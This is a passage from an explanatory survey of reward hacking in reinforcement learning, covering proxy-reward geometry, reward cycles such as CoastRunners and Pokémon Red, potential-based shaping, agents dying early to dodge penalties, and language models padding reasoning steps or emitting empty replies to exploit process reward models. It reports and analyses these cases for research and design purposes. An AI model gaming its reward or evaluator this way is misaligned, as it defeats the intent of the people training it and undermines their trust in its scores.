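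An optimizer that always follows the steepest increase in the proxy first moves in a straight line through the interior of the solid. Both returns rise along this line as long as the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to change direction, and the true return may fall along the new direction.

In a flat slice of such a solid, again with invented numbers, the proxy return is x, the true return is x + 2y, and the available policies satisfy x + y ≤ 3 and y ≥ −2. The search starts at (0, 0) and moves straight to (3, 0), where both returns are 3. To raise x further, it must follow the boundary x + y = 3, losing one unit of y for each unit of x it gains. It stops at the corner (5, −2), where the proxy return is 5 and the true return is 1.

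If the true return were 2x + y, the same slide along the wall would raise it from 6 to 8. The angle between the proxy and the true reward is about 63 degrees in the first case and 27 degrees in the second. The true return is less likely to fall when this angle is smaller, but more likely to fall with more optimization, because each new wall turns the path further from the direction of the proxy.

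Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping early from this picture. The designer estimates θ, the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward. The optimizer stops when the proxy return it gains per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. That length is 1 in the example, so the threshold is sin θ. The straight run gains 1 per unit of distance, and the slide along the wall gains 0.71. If θ is 63 degrees, the threshold is 0.89 and the optimizer stops at the wall, but if θ is 27 degrees, the threshold is 0.45 and it continues to the corner.

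This caution can sacrifice true return. If the true return is 2x + y, a designer who allows for 63 degrees stops at 6 and misses the 8 at the corner. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small environments made of grids, trees and random transitions. It prevented every fall in true return but lost an average of between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. If the real angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds. A designer could estimate θ by having experts judge some behaviour directly, but this requires some of the work that the proxy was supposed to save.

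### Whether a loophole exists and whether a search finds it

The objective, the environment and the set of policies determine whether an unintended policy scores at least as well as the intended one. Whether a search finds that policy also depends on where the search starts, how it moves between policies and when it stops.

If the two blocks in the block-stacking task are the same size, flipping the red block raises its bottom face exactly as high as stacking it properly. The loophole and the intended solution therefore score the same, and the objective alone cannot explain why the arm learned to flip the block. Flipping was presumably easier to find. In Seaquest, by contrast, higher-scoring policies existed, but most runs never found them.

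The two questions are partly linked, because the choice of method can change the set of policies, as when Krčah let his search redesign bodies.

One fair objection is that hackability is a worst-case property. A single bad pair among infinitely many policies makes a proxy hackable, so nearly every proxy is hackable, including those that work well in practice, and the test cannot predict what training will find. Skalse and colleagues largely concede this, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that their definition is arguably too strict. Because the definition is symmetric, it also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, most of which are harmless. They give the example of a robot that is learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

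Experiments by Karwowski and colleagues support the critic, showing that hackable proxies can be much more common than actual losses of true return. They paired random true rewards with proxies at various distances from them. The theorem implies that nearly all such pairs are hackable, but the true return rose and then fell in only 19.3 per cent of the experiments. The environments were artificial and small enough to solve almost exactly, so this figure is weak evidence of how often a proxy written by a person would fail.

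One response is to ignore small disagreements. For learned simulators, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan before the simulator and reality can disagree about two policies by more than a chosen margin. Simple algebra gives a similar limit for rewards. If the proxy and the true reward never differ by more than d at any step, they cannot rank two policies in opposite orders with both gaps larger than d/(1 − γ). With d = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that margin is 0.1. This limit is reassuring for small measurement errors, but an omission usually causes a larger error. If the proxy gives a reward of 1 for a smashed parcel whose true reward is 0, then d is 1 and the margin becomes 10, which is the highest return possible with rewards between 0 and 1.

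Another response is to ask only about the best-scoring policy. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object that Skalse and colleagues' definition is too restrictive and propose one that starts from a reference policy, such as the system already in use. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when the policy with the highest proxy return earns less true return than the reference policy. If the courier's owner already has a robot that delivers 7 intact parcels, replacing it with the rushed one, which delivers 6, would count as reward hacking. If her current robot delivers only 4, the replacement would not count, even though careful driving would have been better still.

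Under this looser definition, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a proxy corrected by its method is not hackable relative to the reference policy. The guarantee holds only relative to that policy, so it is of little use to a designer whose reference policy is poor.

The harm from strong optimization also depends on how large the proxy's errors can get. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports results for a proxy that equals the goal plus an error. If exceptionally good outcomes are more common than equally large errors, selecting for higher scores keeps finding good outcomes. As large errors become relatively more common, more of the highest scores come from errors, so further selection first stops helping and eventually does harm. A loophole that gives an enormous unearned score can cause this harm even if only a tiny fraction of behaviours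 exploit it.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that an incomplete objective can be more harmful when the agent is more capable. They study fixed objectives that score outcomes and not the actions that led to them. They assume that the present state is fairly good and that almost every other outcome is nearly worthless to the designer. If the proxy then carries too little information about the true reward, a sufficiently capable agent produces a far worse outcome than random behaviour would, whereas an agent of limited ability can still do useful work. They also assume that the capable agent knows its environment and finds exactly the policy with the highest score. No real training method does that, and Marklund and colleagues describe most published cases of reward hacking as benign.

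Weak optimization can also mislead a designer about the proxy. Skalse and colleagues identify simple policies with a low proxy return but a high true return as the worrying exception to their dishwashing example. A search may find such policies early, and the designer, seeing good behaviour, may start to trust the proxy. The true return then falls as the search moves on to policies with a higher proxy return.

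## Rewards that can be collected again and again

A reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise the total reward it collects over an episode. If it can earn a small reward, return to its earlier state and earn the same reward again, repeating this may earn more than doing the task. A loop of behaviour that earns net positive reward on each pass is called a reward cycle.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. An agent that can barely balance will almost never reach a goal that far away by accident, so they added a shaping reward. In their first experiments, the agent earned reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away. It learned to ride around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.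 Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation that the reward function had rewarded this behaviour.

Suppose the agent earned one point for every metre it moved closer to the goal. Riding in a circle with a radius of 50 metres, it would get 100 metres closer during half of each lap, earning 100 points, and then move away again without losing any. Ten laps would earn as many points as riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away, and the agent could keep circling to earn more.

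*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a similar case, a soccer-playing robot that David Andre and Astro Teller were training. Possession matters in soccer, so Andre and Teller rewarded the robot for touching the ball. It learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, which let it touch the ball as often as possible. Andre and Teller also evolved a team of simulated soccer players by genetic programming, a method that breeds computer programs. The vibrating player may have come from that work, but Ng and colleagues heard the story privately and do not name the training method, so it is safer not to count it as an evolutionary case.

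### Shaping rewards that cancel around a loop

Klassen reduces the bicycle's problem to a row of four positions leading to a goal. The agent loses 1 point for every move except the final move into the goal, which earns 100. Rewards are not discounted. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each forward move before the last one. The table compares this bonus with a version that also subtracts 3 points for each backward move.

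| Move | Original reward | Bonus for forward moves only | Bonus forward, equal penalty back |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step forward | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| One step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back again | −2 | 1 | −2 |

With the one-sided bonus, the agent earns a point every time it goes forward and back, so it can always raise its total by making one more round trip before it finishes. If the designer adds the matching penalty, the agent loses 2 points on each round trip, as it did before the designer added anything.

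Potential-based shaping generalizes this repair. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which works like height on a map. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the task's own discount factor. The discounted sum of these extra rewards begins

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁), and the second takes it away again. Every later potential cancels in the same way except the last, so after T steps the total is

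γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Without discounting (γ = 1), the shaping rewards around a loop add up to zero because the loop ends at the potential where it began. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, writes that no cycle yields a net benefit from this kind of shaping. With discounting, a loop can yield positive shaping rewards, but no net benefit over the alternatives. If γ = 0.9 and a state has a potential of −10, an agent that stays there receives −9 + 10 = 1 at every step, which looks like a reward cycle. Over an endless run, the discounted rewards total 10. But an agent that leaves at once for a state with zero potential receives 10 immediately, and nothing more from shaping if it stays there. Shaping therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer either choice.

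For every policy, as T grows, γ^T shrinks towards zero and the total shaping reward approaches −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal with potential-based shaping if and only if it is optimal without it. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal, which matters because real training seldom finds the exact optimum.

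Episodes that end need an extra condition, because the final potential no longer shrinks to zero. Suppose a ride can end at the goal or in a ditch just short of it, and the ditch has a high potential because it is close to the goal. An agent that crashes there keeps the shaping reward for getting close, which could make crashing more attractive than a safe but slower ride. The designer can prevent this by setting the potential to zero at every state where an episode ends. The last step then removes the potential the agent has built up, so shaping again adds −Φ(s₀) to every complete episode. For tasks without discounting, the theorem also assumes that every policy eventually ends the episode.

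Ng and colleagues show that potential-based shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive constant are the only changes to the reward that are safe in every possible environment. A designer who knows the environment may still use other bonuses safely. For example, a bonus for each forward move does no harm on a single one-way road, because the agent cannot go back to collect it again.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the future reward from each action in each state. Wiewiora proves that a learner that starts with the potential added to its Q-values makes the same updates as one that receives potential-based shaping rewards. Under most common ways of choosing actions, the two learners also behave identically. Potential-based shaping therefore acts as an initial guess about where reward is likely to be, which the learner can correct with experience.

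A poor hint can still slow learning greatly. Wiewiora warns that if the initial Q-values are too low, a learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. The ideal potential of a state is the best return the agent could get from it, which the designer does not know in advance. Klassen describes an approximation for a grid where every move subtracts 1 point and about 80 per cent of attempted moves succeed. The approximate potential is the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

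### When the loop is in the original score

The best-known reward cycle comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. They trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. People understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course.

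The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way around the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. According to OpenAI, its score was higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

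CoastRunners is stronger evidence of a flawed objective than the bicycle experiment is. Randløv and Alstrøm found that their reward favoured circling, but their agent may also have circled because it had never found the goal, which was a kilometre away. In CoastRunners, the loop scored more than any normal finish, so a more thorough search would not have led the agent to finish the race normally.

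Potential-based shaping would not have helped either, because it preserves the best policy for the original reward. Here that reward was the game's own score, which already favoured the lagoon. Dharna and colleagues observe that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out a little differently or the track had no lagoon. A designer therefore has to examine the reward together with the environment. For example, points for collecting objects along a route may be a sensible reward only when the objects don't come back.

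An invented boat race shows how large a bonus for finishing would have to be. Suppose the course takes 200 steps and has 20 targets worth one point each. In a lagoon beside the start, three targets reappear every 12 steps, so a boat circling there earns a point every four steps. In an episode of 1,000 steps, circling earns 250 points, while racing earns 20 points plus the bonus. The bonus must exceed 230 points for racing to earn more than circling for the whole episode.

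However large the bonus is, a boat can earn 200 more points by circling before it races than by racing immediately. It circles for 800 steps to collect those points, then uses the last 200 steps to race and collect the 20 targets and the bonus.

Discounting can solve this problem, because each lap in the lagoon delays the bonus and so reduces its value. At γ = 0.99, circling is worth about 24.6 points and the targets on the course about 8.3. A bonus of 121 points would be worth about 16.4 at the start of the race, just enough to make setting off at once the best choice. A bonus that shrinks with finishing time would also discourage waiting.

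### Shields, monsters and flowers

Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues about a reward cycle in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of video game battles. The designers rewarded agents for reducing enemy units' hit points or shield points. Units of one race, the Protoss, regenerate their shields. The agents learned to leave these units alive when they could have destroyed them, let their shields recover, and then damage them again for more reward.

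As with the bicycle, the reward counted change in only one direction. If agents had lost as much reward for a shield's recovery as they gained for damaging it, their total reward, without discounting, would have depended only on the enemy's condition at the start and end of the battle. Wearing down the same shield repeatedly would have earned nothing extra.

In the game NetHack, the player has to retrieve an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and bring it back to the surface. This feat, called Ascension, is so rare that an agent rewarded only for achieving it learns nothing. Researchers therefore usually train agents on the game score, which also rises when they kill monsters, collect gold or go deeper. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 NetHack competition stayed on the early levels and kept killing monsters instead of making progress.

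NetHack is weaker evidence of a reward cycle than CoastRunners. An agent that cannot survive on the deeper levels has good reason to stay near the surface under almost any reward, so it may camp there as much because of limited ability as because of the score. In CoastRunners, human players could finish the race, but circling scored higher than finishing.

Peter Whidden's agent for the video game Pokémon Red found a less obvious source of repeated reward. Whidden wanted it to explore, so his program stored shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen and rewarded it whenever the current screen did not closely match any of them. The agent soon left the room where the game begins, but then got stuck in a part of the first town with animated flowers, water and walking characters. These combined in so many ways that the agent kept being rewarded for new screens without going anywhere. Researchers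 call this the noisy TV problem, because an agent rewarded for novelty could watch static on a television forever.

Whidden's program was supposed to reward each screen only once, but such a rule works only if the program can recognize what it has already rewarded. Whidden solved the problem by raising the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent then explored the rest of the map.

According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate, but it can still change which route an agent prefers. Bonuses at every step are a more direct problem because they can give the agent a reason to prolong the episode.

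### Reasoning steps that add up

A language model that gets a single reward for a correct final answer cannot increase it by repeating a step. But a single reward gives little guidance on a long solution, so some developers also use a process reward model, a network trained to judge each step of the reasoning. If the scores for all the steps are added up, the language model can increase its total reward by writing more steps.

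In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct answers and adding the sum of the process rewards for its individual steps. The model's solutions grew longer and contained many more steps, some of them only a single word or an emoji. It was less accurate than a model rewarded only for correct answers.

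In one example, the model had to find the tenth term of a number sequence. The first five steps of its solution, such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", scored between 0.93 and 0.98. The model then kept adding steps that contributed nothing, and its return reached 146.42. Towards the end, one step consisted only of the word "ready" and scored 0.12, and another consisted only of "nothing" and scored 0.13. Any score above zero from the reward model raised the total, so the model got a higher return by writing a useless step than by stopping.

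Gao and colleagues partly blame the reward model, which they found could not reliably recognize meaningless repetition. Some of the nonsense steps received undeserved scores, and those are learned-evaluator errors. But a more accurate reward model would still have left a loophole. Its task was to score each step for correctness, and a correct step is still correct when repeated, so adding up accurate scores would still have rewarded padding.

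Gao and colleagues tried two repairs. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 earns nothing and a step that scores 0.13 loses 0.77, so another step can lower the total but not raise it. The second, Delta, uses the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. The intermediate scores cancel when these differences are added, much as potentials do, so the total stays bounded however many steps the model writes. Both methods stabilized training in models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights.

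*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum of step rewards with their minimum, so a solution scores only as high as its worst step. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and −0.5, their sum is 1.2 and their minimum is −0.5. Adding ten filler steps that score 0.1 each would raise the sum to 2.2 but leave the minimum unchanged.

When Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the sum of its process rewards, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to around 30, from 39.5 before training. Reasoning steps that discussed how to approach a problem scored higher than those that tried to solve it, and the model learned to write only the first kind. When the minimum reward was used instead of the sum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps, and the best version of the model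 averaged 49.3.

The minimum did not prevent every kind of reward hacking. At step 270, the true success rate fell sharply while the process reward rose. The model had learned to give replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or no reply at all. The reward model gave these high scores because it processes text from left to right and could not take into account that no solution would follow. Cheng and colleagues saw this learned-evaluator error in every experiment that relied only on process rewards. Adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the best average to 53.3.

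Repetition can also come back without a reward cycle. In a separate run that combined both kinds of reward, the program that checked final answers began to accept some long, highly repetitive solutions as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried giving these solutions no reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists Clip and Delta among the remedies for repetition and excessive length. Another survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), agrees with Cheng and colleagues that summing is a primary cause of hacking with process rewards. It also warns that every additional shaping reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

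A model rewarded for length can earn more with each token it writes. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes a model whose reasoning became much shorter after about 70 training steps, as it began to guess instead of working through the question. The researchers first tried a reward that kept rising with length, then added a target length to prevent endless text. In their final version, the model gets a length bonus only if its answer is correct, and the bonus stops growing at the target.

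Potential-based shaping can also be applied to language models, but its guarantee is easy to lose. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes using a network's token-by-token estimates of length as the potential. The guarantee then holds only if the return and the shaping reward use the same discount factor and the potential stays fixed while the policy learns. If the potential changes during learning, so does the shaping reward, and the theorem no longer applies directly. *SHAPE* (2026) rewards a model for reasoning that brings it closer to a solution, but its discount factor varies with the length of each segment. The standard theorem assumes a constant discount factor, so it does not directly cover this method.

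### Why a single measurement cannot contain a cycle

A reward cycle is possible only if repeating the behaviour keeps adding to the total. If a fitness function measures only the greatest height a creature reaches, a second jump to the same height adds nothing. Walking in a circle back to the same spot doesn't change the score when only the final position is measured. Krčah's poles, which scored well by falling over, could not have scored more by getting up and falling again.

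Evolutionary algorithms usually receive only one number per trial, but they can still find reward cycles when that number is a total of rewards collected during the trial. The Q\*bert player that kept luring enemies off the edge came from an evolutionary algorithm that received only the final score of each game, the total of the points earned during play.

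## Ending the episode, avoiding penalties and scoring a single moment

The boat in CoastRunners scored well by never finishing the race. Under a different reward, an agent can get the highest score by ending the episode as fast as possible, even by dying. Both behaviours are degenerate optima, meaning best-scoring solutions that avoid the task.

### When dying early is the best policy

Designers who want an agent to finish quickly often subtract points for each step it takes. In a maze, for example, an agent might lose 1 point per step, gain 20 points for reaching a goal 30 steps from the start, and lose 5 points for falling into a pit 3 steps from the start. Reaching either the goal or the pit ends the episode, and rewards are not discounted.

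- Walking to the goal returns 20 − 30 = −10.
- Jumping into the pit returns −5 − 3 = −8.

Jumping is the best policy because reaching the goal takes 27 more steps. A designer who compares only +20 with −5 will miss this.

Reaching the goal scores higher than falling into the pit if g − 30 > −8, which means the goal's reward g must be more than 22 points. Raising the pit's penalty above 7 points would also work, as would cutting the penalty per step below about 0.93 points. In general, the goal's reward plus the pit's penalty must exceed the total penalty for the extra steps to the goal.

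A goal reward of 25 points makes reaching the goal the best policy, but the agent may still fail to learn it. An untrained agent might wander for 200 steps before it reaches the goal, for a return of −175, whereas jumping into the pit gives −8. The agent then learns to jump and hardly ever reaches the goal again. A safer fix is to remove the penalty for each step and rely on discounting. At γ = 0.99, a goal reward of 20 points has a discounted value of 14.9 if the agent takes 30 steps and 2.7 if it takes 200. Both are better than the pit's −4.9, and the agent still earns more by reaching the goal sooner.

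The pit is attractive because rewards stop when the episode ends, and zero is better than a run of negative rewards. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual convention of treating the end of an episode as a state the agent can never leave, with zero reward forever. I doubt that many designers choose that zero deliberately. Potential-based shaping does not add to this incentive if the potential is set to zero at the end of an episode, but it cannot remove an incentive already present in the original reward.

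In the Atari game Road Runner, the player flees from a coyote and scores points by eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that learned to get killed at a precise moment on Level 1. This made them repeat part of that level, where they earned more points than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Saunders and colleagues credit the discovery to earlier work.

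Road Runner differs from the pit in two ways. First, dying returns the agent to easy points instead of ending a run of losses, so the exploit is partly a reward cycle. Second, the exploit depends partly on the agent's limited skill. Saunders and colleagues call the behaviour a local optimum, meaning that it beats similar policies but is not the best overall, and an agent that had mastered Level 2 would presumably have less reason to die.

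Saunders and colleagues tried to stop the deaths by having a person watch the agent for four and a half hours and block moves that would get it killed on Level 1. A neural network trained on that person's decisions then took over. It blocked the usual way of dying, but after 16 million frames the agent found another, running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. The network had presumably never learned to recognize danger in that position. Correcting mistakes in its training data and retraining it cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The second way of dying depended on an error by a learned evaluator, but the incentive to die still came from the game's score.

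A program can also avoid a loss by pausing the game. In 2013 the computer scientist Tom Murphy VII wrote a program that played Nintendo games by trying out button presses in an emulator and keeping those that best raised certain numbers in the console's memory. It had picked out those numbers from a recording of human play. Because it worked by this kind of search, the program belongs to none of the three optimizer families. It was bad at Tetris, and when the blocks had piled up so high that the next one would end the game, it paused the game and left it paused, since playing on could only make things worse. A designer could close this loophole by preventing the program from pressing pause.

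### When finishing costs too much

The opposite mistake is to reward the agent for every step, as designers often do for robots that have to stay upright. Suppose each step earns 1 point, reaching the goal 30 steps away still earns 20 points, and the episode stops after 1,000 steps. An agent that goes straight to the goal scores 50 points, while one that wanders until time runs out scores 1,000.

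If the goal were worth more than 970 points, going straight there would score more than wandering for the whole episode. But the agent would score even more by wandering first and reaching the goal on the last step, just as the boat in the invented race did best by circling before it raced. Discounting helps here too. At γ = 0.99, an endless series of single points is worth 100. The step into the goal also earns one of those points, so the agent does best to finish at once if the goal is worth more than 99.

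Some training methods include such a bonus although nobody decided to add one. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert's demonstrations while a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's actions from the agent's. The agent earns reward for actions that look like the expert's. One common reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that an action came from the expert. This reward is never negative. Another is log D, which is never positive. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows that the first formula rewards an agent for prolonging the episode and the second for cutting it short, regardless of what the expert did.

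Their example has two positions and a goal. The expert moves from position 1 to position 2 and then to the goal. A detour goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. Under the never-negative formula, a fully trained discriminator gives a reward of about 0.3 for the step from 1 to 2, 0.477 for the step into the goal, and almost nothing for the step back, which the expert never took. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route returns about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06, so an agent that copies the expert perfectly scores less than one that takes the detour.

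The same bias can make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that output 0.5 for every action, and trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. The agent had no demonstrations, yet it earned about a third of the expert's reward. The discriminator's constant output gave it the same positive reward at every step, so it learned to stay up.

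The bonus hurt performance on tasks that reward speed. A simulated robot arm had to touch a particular block in as few frames as possible, or push one block next to another. With the never-negative formula and 600 human demonstrations, the agent failed completely. A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but an untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so most of its early rewards are negative. Agents trained with this formula often learned to end the episode early.

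A learned network supplies these rewards, but I would not call the failures learned-evaluator errors, because the incentive to stay or leave exists even when the network has learned nothing. The objective lacks a sensible value for the end of the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues had the discriminator learn this value by adding the end state to the demonstrations and to the agent's own records. Ending an episode then earns a high reward if the expert does it and a low one if the expert does not. With this change, the agent quickly learned both robot-arm tasks.

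### Endings that the training software imposes

Training programs usually cut an episode off after a fixed number of steps, and this also affects which behaviour is best. Pardo and colleagues illustrate it with two states. In state A, the agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump to state B, which earns 1 point. It can never leave B, and it loses a point for every step it spends there. If the episode lasts 10 steps, the best policy is to wait for nine and jump on the tenth, so that the episode ends before the losses begin.

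Something similar happened in Hopper when Pardo and colleagues told the agent how much time was left in a 300-step episode. It learned to hop forward and then dive just before the end to gain some extra distance, which they call a "photo finish". An agent that was trained without discounting and did not know the remaining time stood still and collected the points for staying upright. This is the same loitering as in the previous example, but observed in a real experiment.

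Whether the dive is a loophole depends on the task. If the aim is to get as far as possible in 300 steps, the hopping robot's dive is as legitimate as a sprinter's lunge at the line. But most people who train a walking robot want it to keep walking, and set a time limit only so that it practises from many starting positions. The time limit then keeps everything after the fall out of the score.

Pardo and colleagues propose a different repair for each aim. If the time limit belongs to the task, the agent should know how much time remains. If the limit is only a convenience, the learning algorithm should distinguish it from a real ending. After each step, many algorithms move their estimate of a state's value towards a target:

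- after a real ending, such as a fall, the target is r
- after any other step, including one cut off by the time limit, the target is r + γ × V(s′)

Here r is the reward just received and V(s′) is the estimated value of the state the agent has reached. The second line gives the agent credit for the reward it could have earned by continuing, so it no longer gains by falling over at the last moment. An agent trained this way on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

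The same incentives arise in evolutionary algorithms when the fitness function adds up points during a trial and a candidate can change how long the trial lasts. A language model ends an episode by producing the token that marks the end of its answer. Clip, one of the repairs for padded reasoning, gives every reasoning step a reward of zero or less. Under that rule alone, an empty answer would get the best possible score, and only the separate reward for a correct final answer favors writing anything.

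### Penalties that miss their target

An optimizer can also avoid a penalty without ending the episode early, by reducing the quantity that triggers the penalty while leaving the problem in place. GenProg is an evolutionary program that repairs faulty software, scoring each modified version on a set of tests. Lehman and colleagues report that in one project, the fitness function limited each version's processor time to prevent runaway computation. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which never finished but stayed within the limit because they computed nothing while asleep.

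The researchers presumably wanted programs that finish in a reasonable time, and processor time is a good proxy for that as long as programs don't sleep. A limit on elapsed time would have caught the ones that did. Lehman and colleagues do not say how many tests the sleeping programs passed. A program that never produces output should fail most of them, so sleeping may have been an advantage mainly over versions that exceeded the processor-time limit. Lehman and colleagues say only that the researchers eventually stopped such tricks by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviours.

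Reinforcement learning agents can also avoid penalties by doing nothing. In a small grid used by Pardo and colleagues, an agent loses a point for each move but none for standing still. An agent that is given the remaining time stays where it is when it has too little to reach a goal. Inactivity is correct in that grid, but the same incentive exists for any agent whose expected gains are smaller than the penalties it risks by trying.

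### Long wrong answers

The nearest equivalent in language-model training is a penalty that becomes weaker as an answer grows longer. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) measures how far each answer beats or trails its group by an advantage:

A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A negative advantage makes an answer's tokens less likely. But GRPO also averages over the tokens in each answer, so each token has a weight of

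A / (number of tokens in the answer)

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the effect of this division in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. For example, in a group of two correct answers (reward 1) and two wrong ones (reward 0), the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The last column shows their fix, Dr. GRPO, with a constant of 1,000.

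| Answer | Tokens | Weight per token, GRPO | Weight per token, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 100 | +0.010 | +0.0005 |
| Correct, long | 1,000 | +0.001 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, short | 100 | −0.010 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −0.001 | −0.0005 |

GRPO penalises each token in the long wrong answer a tenth as much as each token in the short one. Training therefore pushes the model away from short mistakes faster than from long ones. Among correct answers, however, it favours short ones.

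Dr. GRPO divides by the same constant for every answer, such as the maximum answer length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, which had given extra weight to questions the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model trained by reinforcement learning without first being trained on worked examples, wrote longer answers as training went on, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues suspected that part of the growth came from GRPO's formula. They compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics problems. With both methods, answers grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept growing even when the reward was rising more slowly, whereas Dr. GRPO limited this growth, made wrong answers much shorter, and performed about as well on five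 benchmarks.

The fault here lies in the rule that turns rewards into changes to the weights, not in the reward itself. A long wrong answer earns 0, just as a short one does, so the model cannot raise its score by making a wrong answer longer. This case is therefore less like the sleeping programs than it first appears.

In some software, dividing by answer length is a bug. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, and found that all five include this division, although PPO's published formula does not. They speculate that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every block of text has the same length and the division only changes the scale. GRPO's published formula does contain the division, so software that follows it works as documented.

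Later work supports the direction of the bias more clearly than its size. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a simpler training method also produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones. *R²PO* (2026) reports that wrong answers grew from an average of 281 tokens early in GRPO training to 295 later, while correct answers stayed at about 212. This fits the prediction, but the growth is only 5 per cent and the sample was 100 school-level mathematics problems.

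*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the effect "not very significant" in GRPO, because the pushes from correct and wrong answers roughly balance. It finds the effect more pronounced in GSPO, a related method. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct answers with training on wrong ones, and found the same performance trends after switching to the corrected formula.

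*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that longer answers were more often wrong across many models and six sets of mathematics problems, though the pattern was weaker in models without reasoning training. Hard questions probably lead to both longer answers and more errors, so long wrong answers alone are poor evidence of the bias. The side-by-side comparison by Liu and colleagues is much better evidence.

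Dividing by length can also favour short outputs. In the image-recognition task of *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), where a longer output lists more objects, short outputs were more likely to beat the group's average early in training. The division strengthened their advantage, so the model learned to report too few objects. Removing the division eliminates this bias as well.

According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the repair makes the updates noisier. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) compares averaging within each answer with another common choice, averaging over all the tokens in the group at once, and finds neither fully satisfactory. The second method gives long answers more total influence, so if wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones, the updates put more weight on discouraging wrong answers.

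### Scoring a single moment

Snapshot scoring, which relies on a single measurement, may record a state or a peak value without checking how the creature got there or whether it can stay there.

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks, and wanted some of them to move across land. According to Lehman and colleagues, he scored each creature on its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further.

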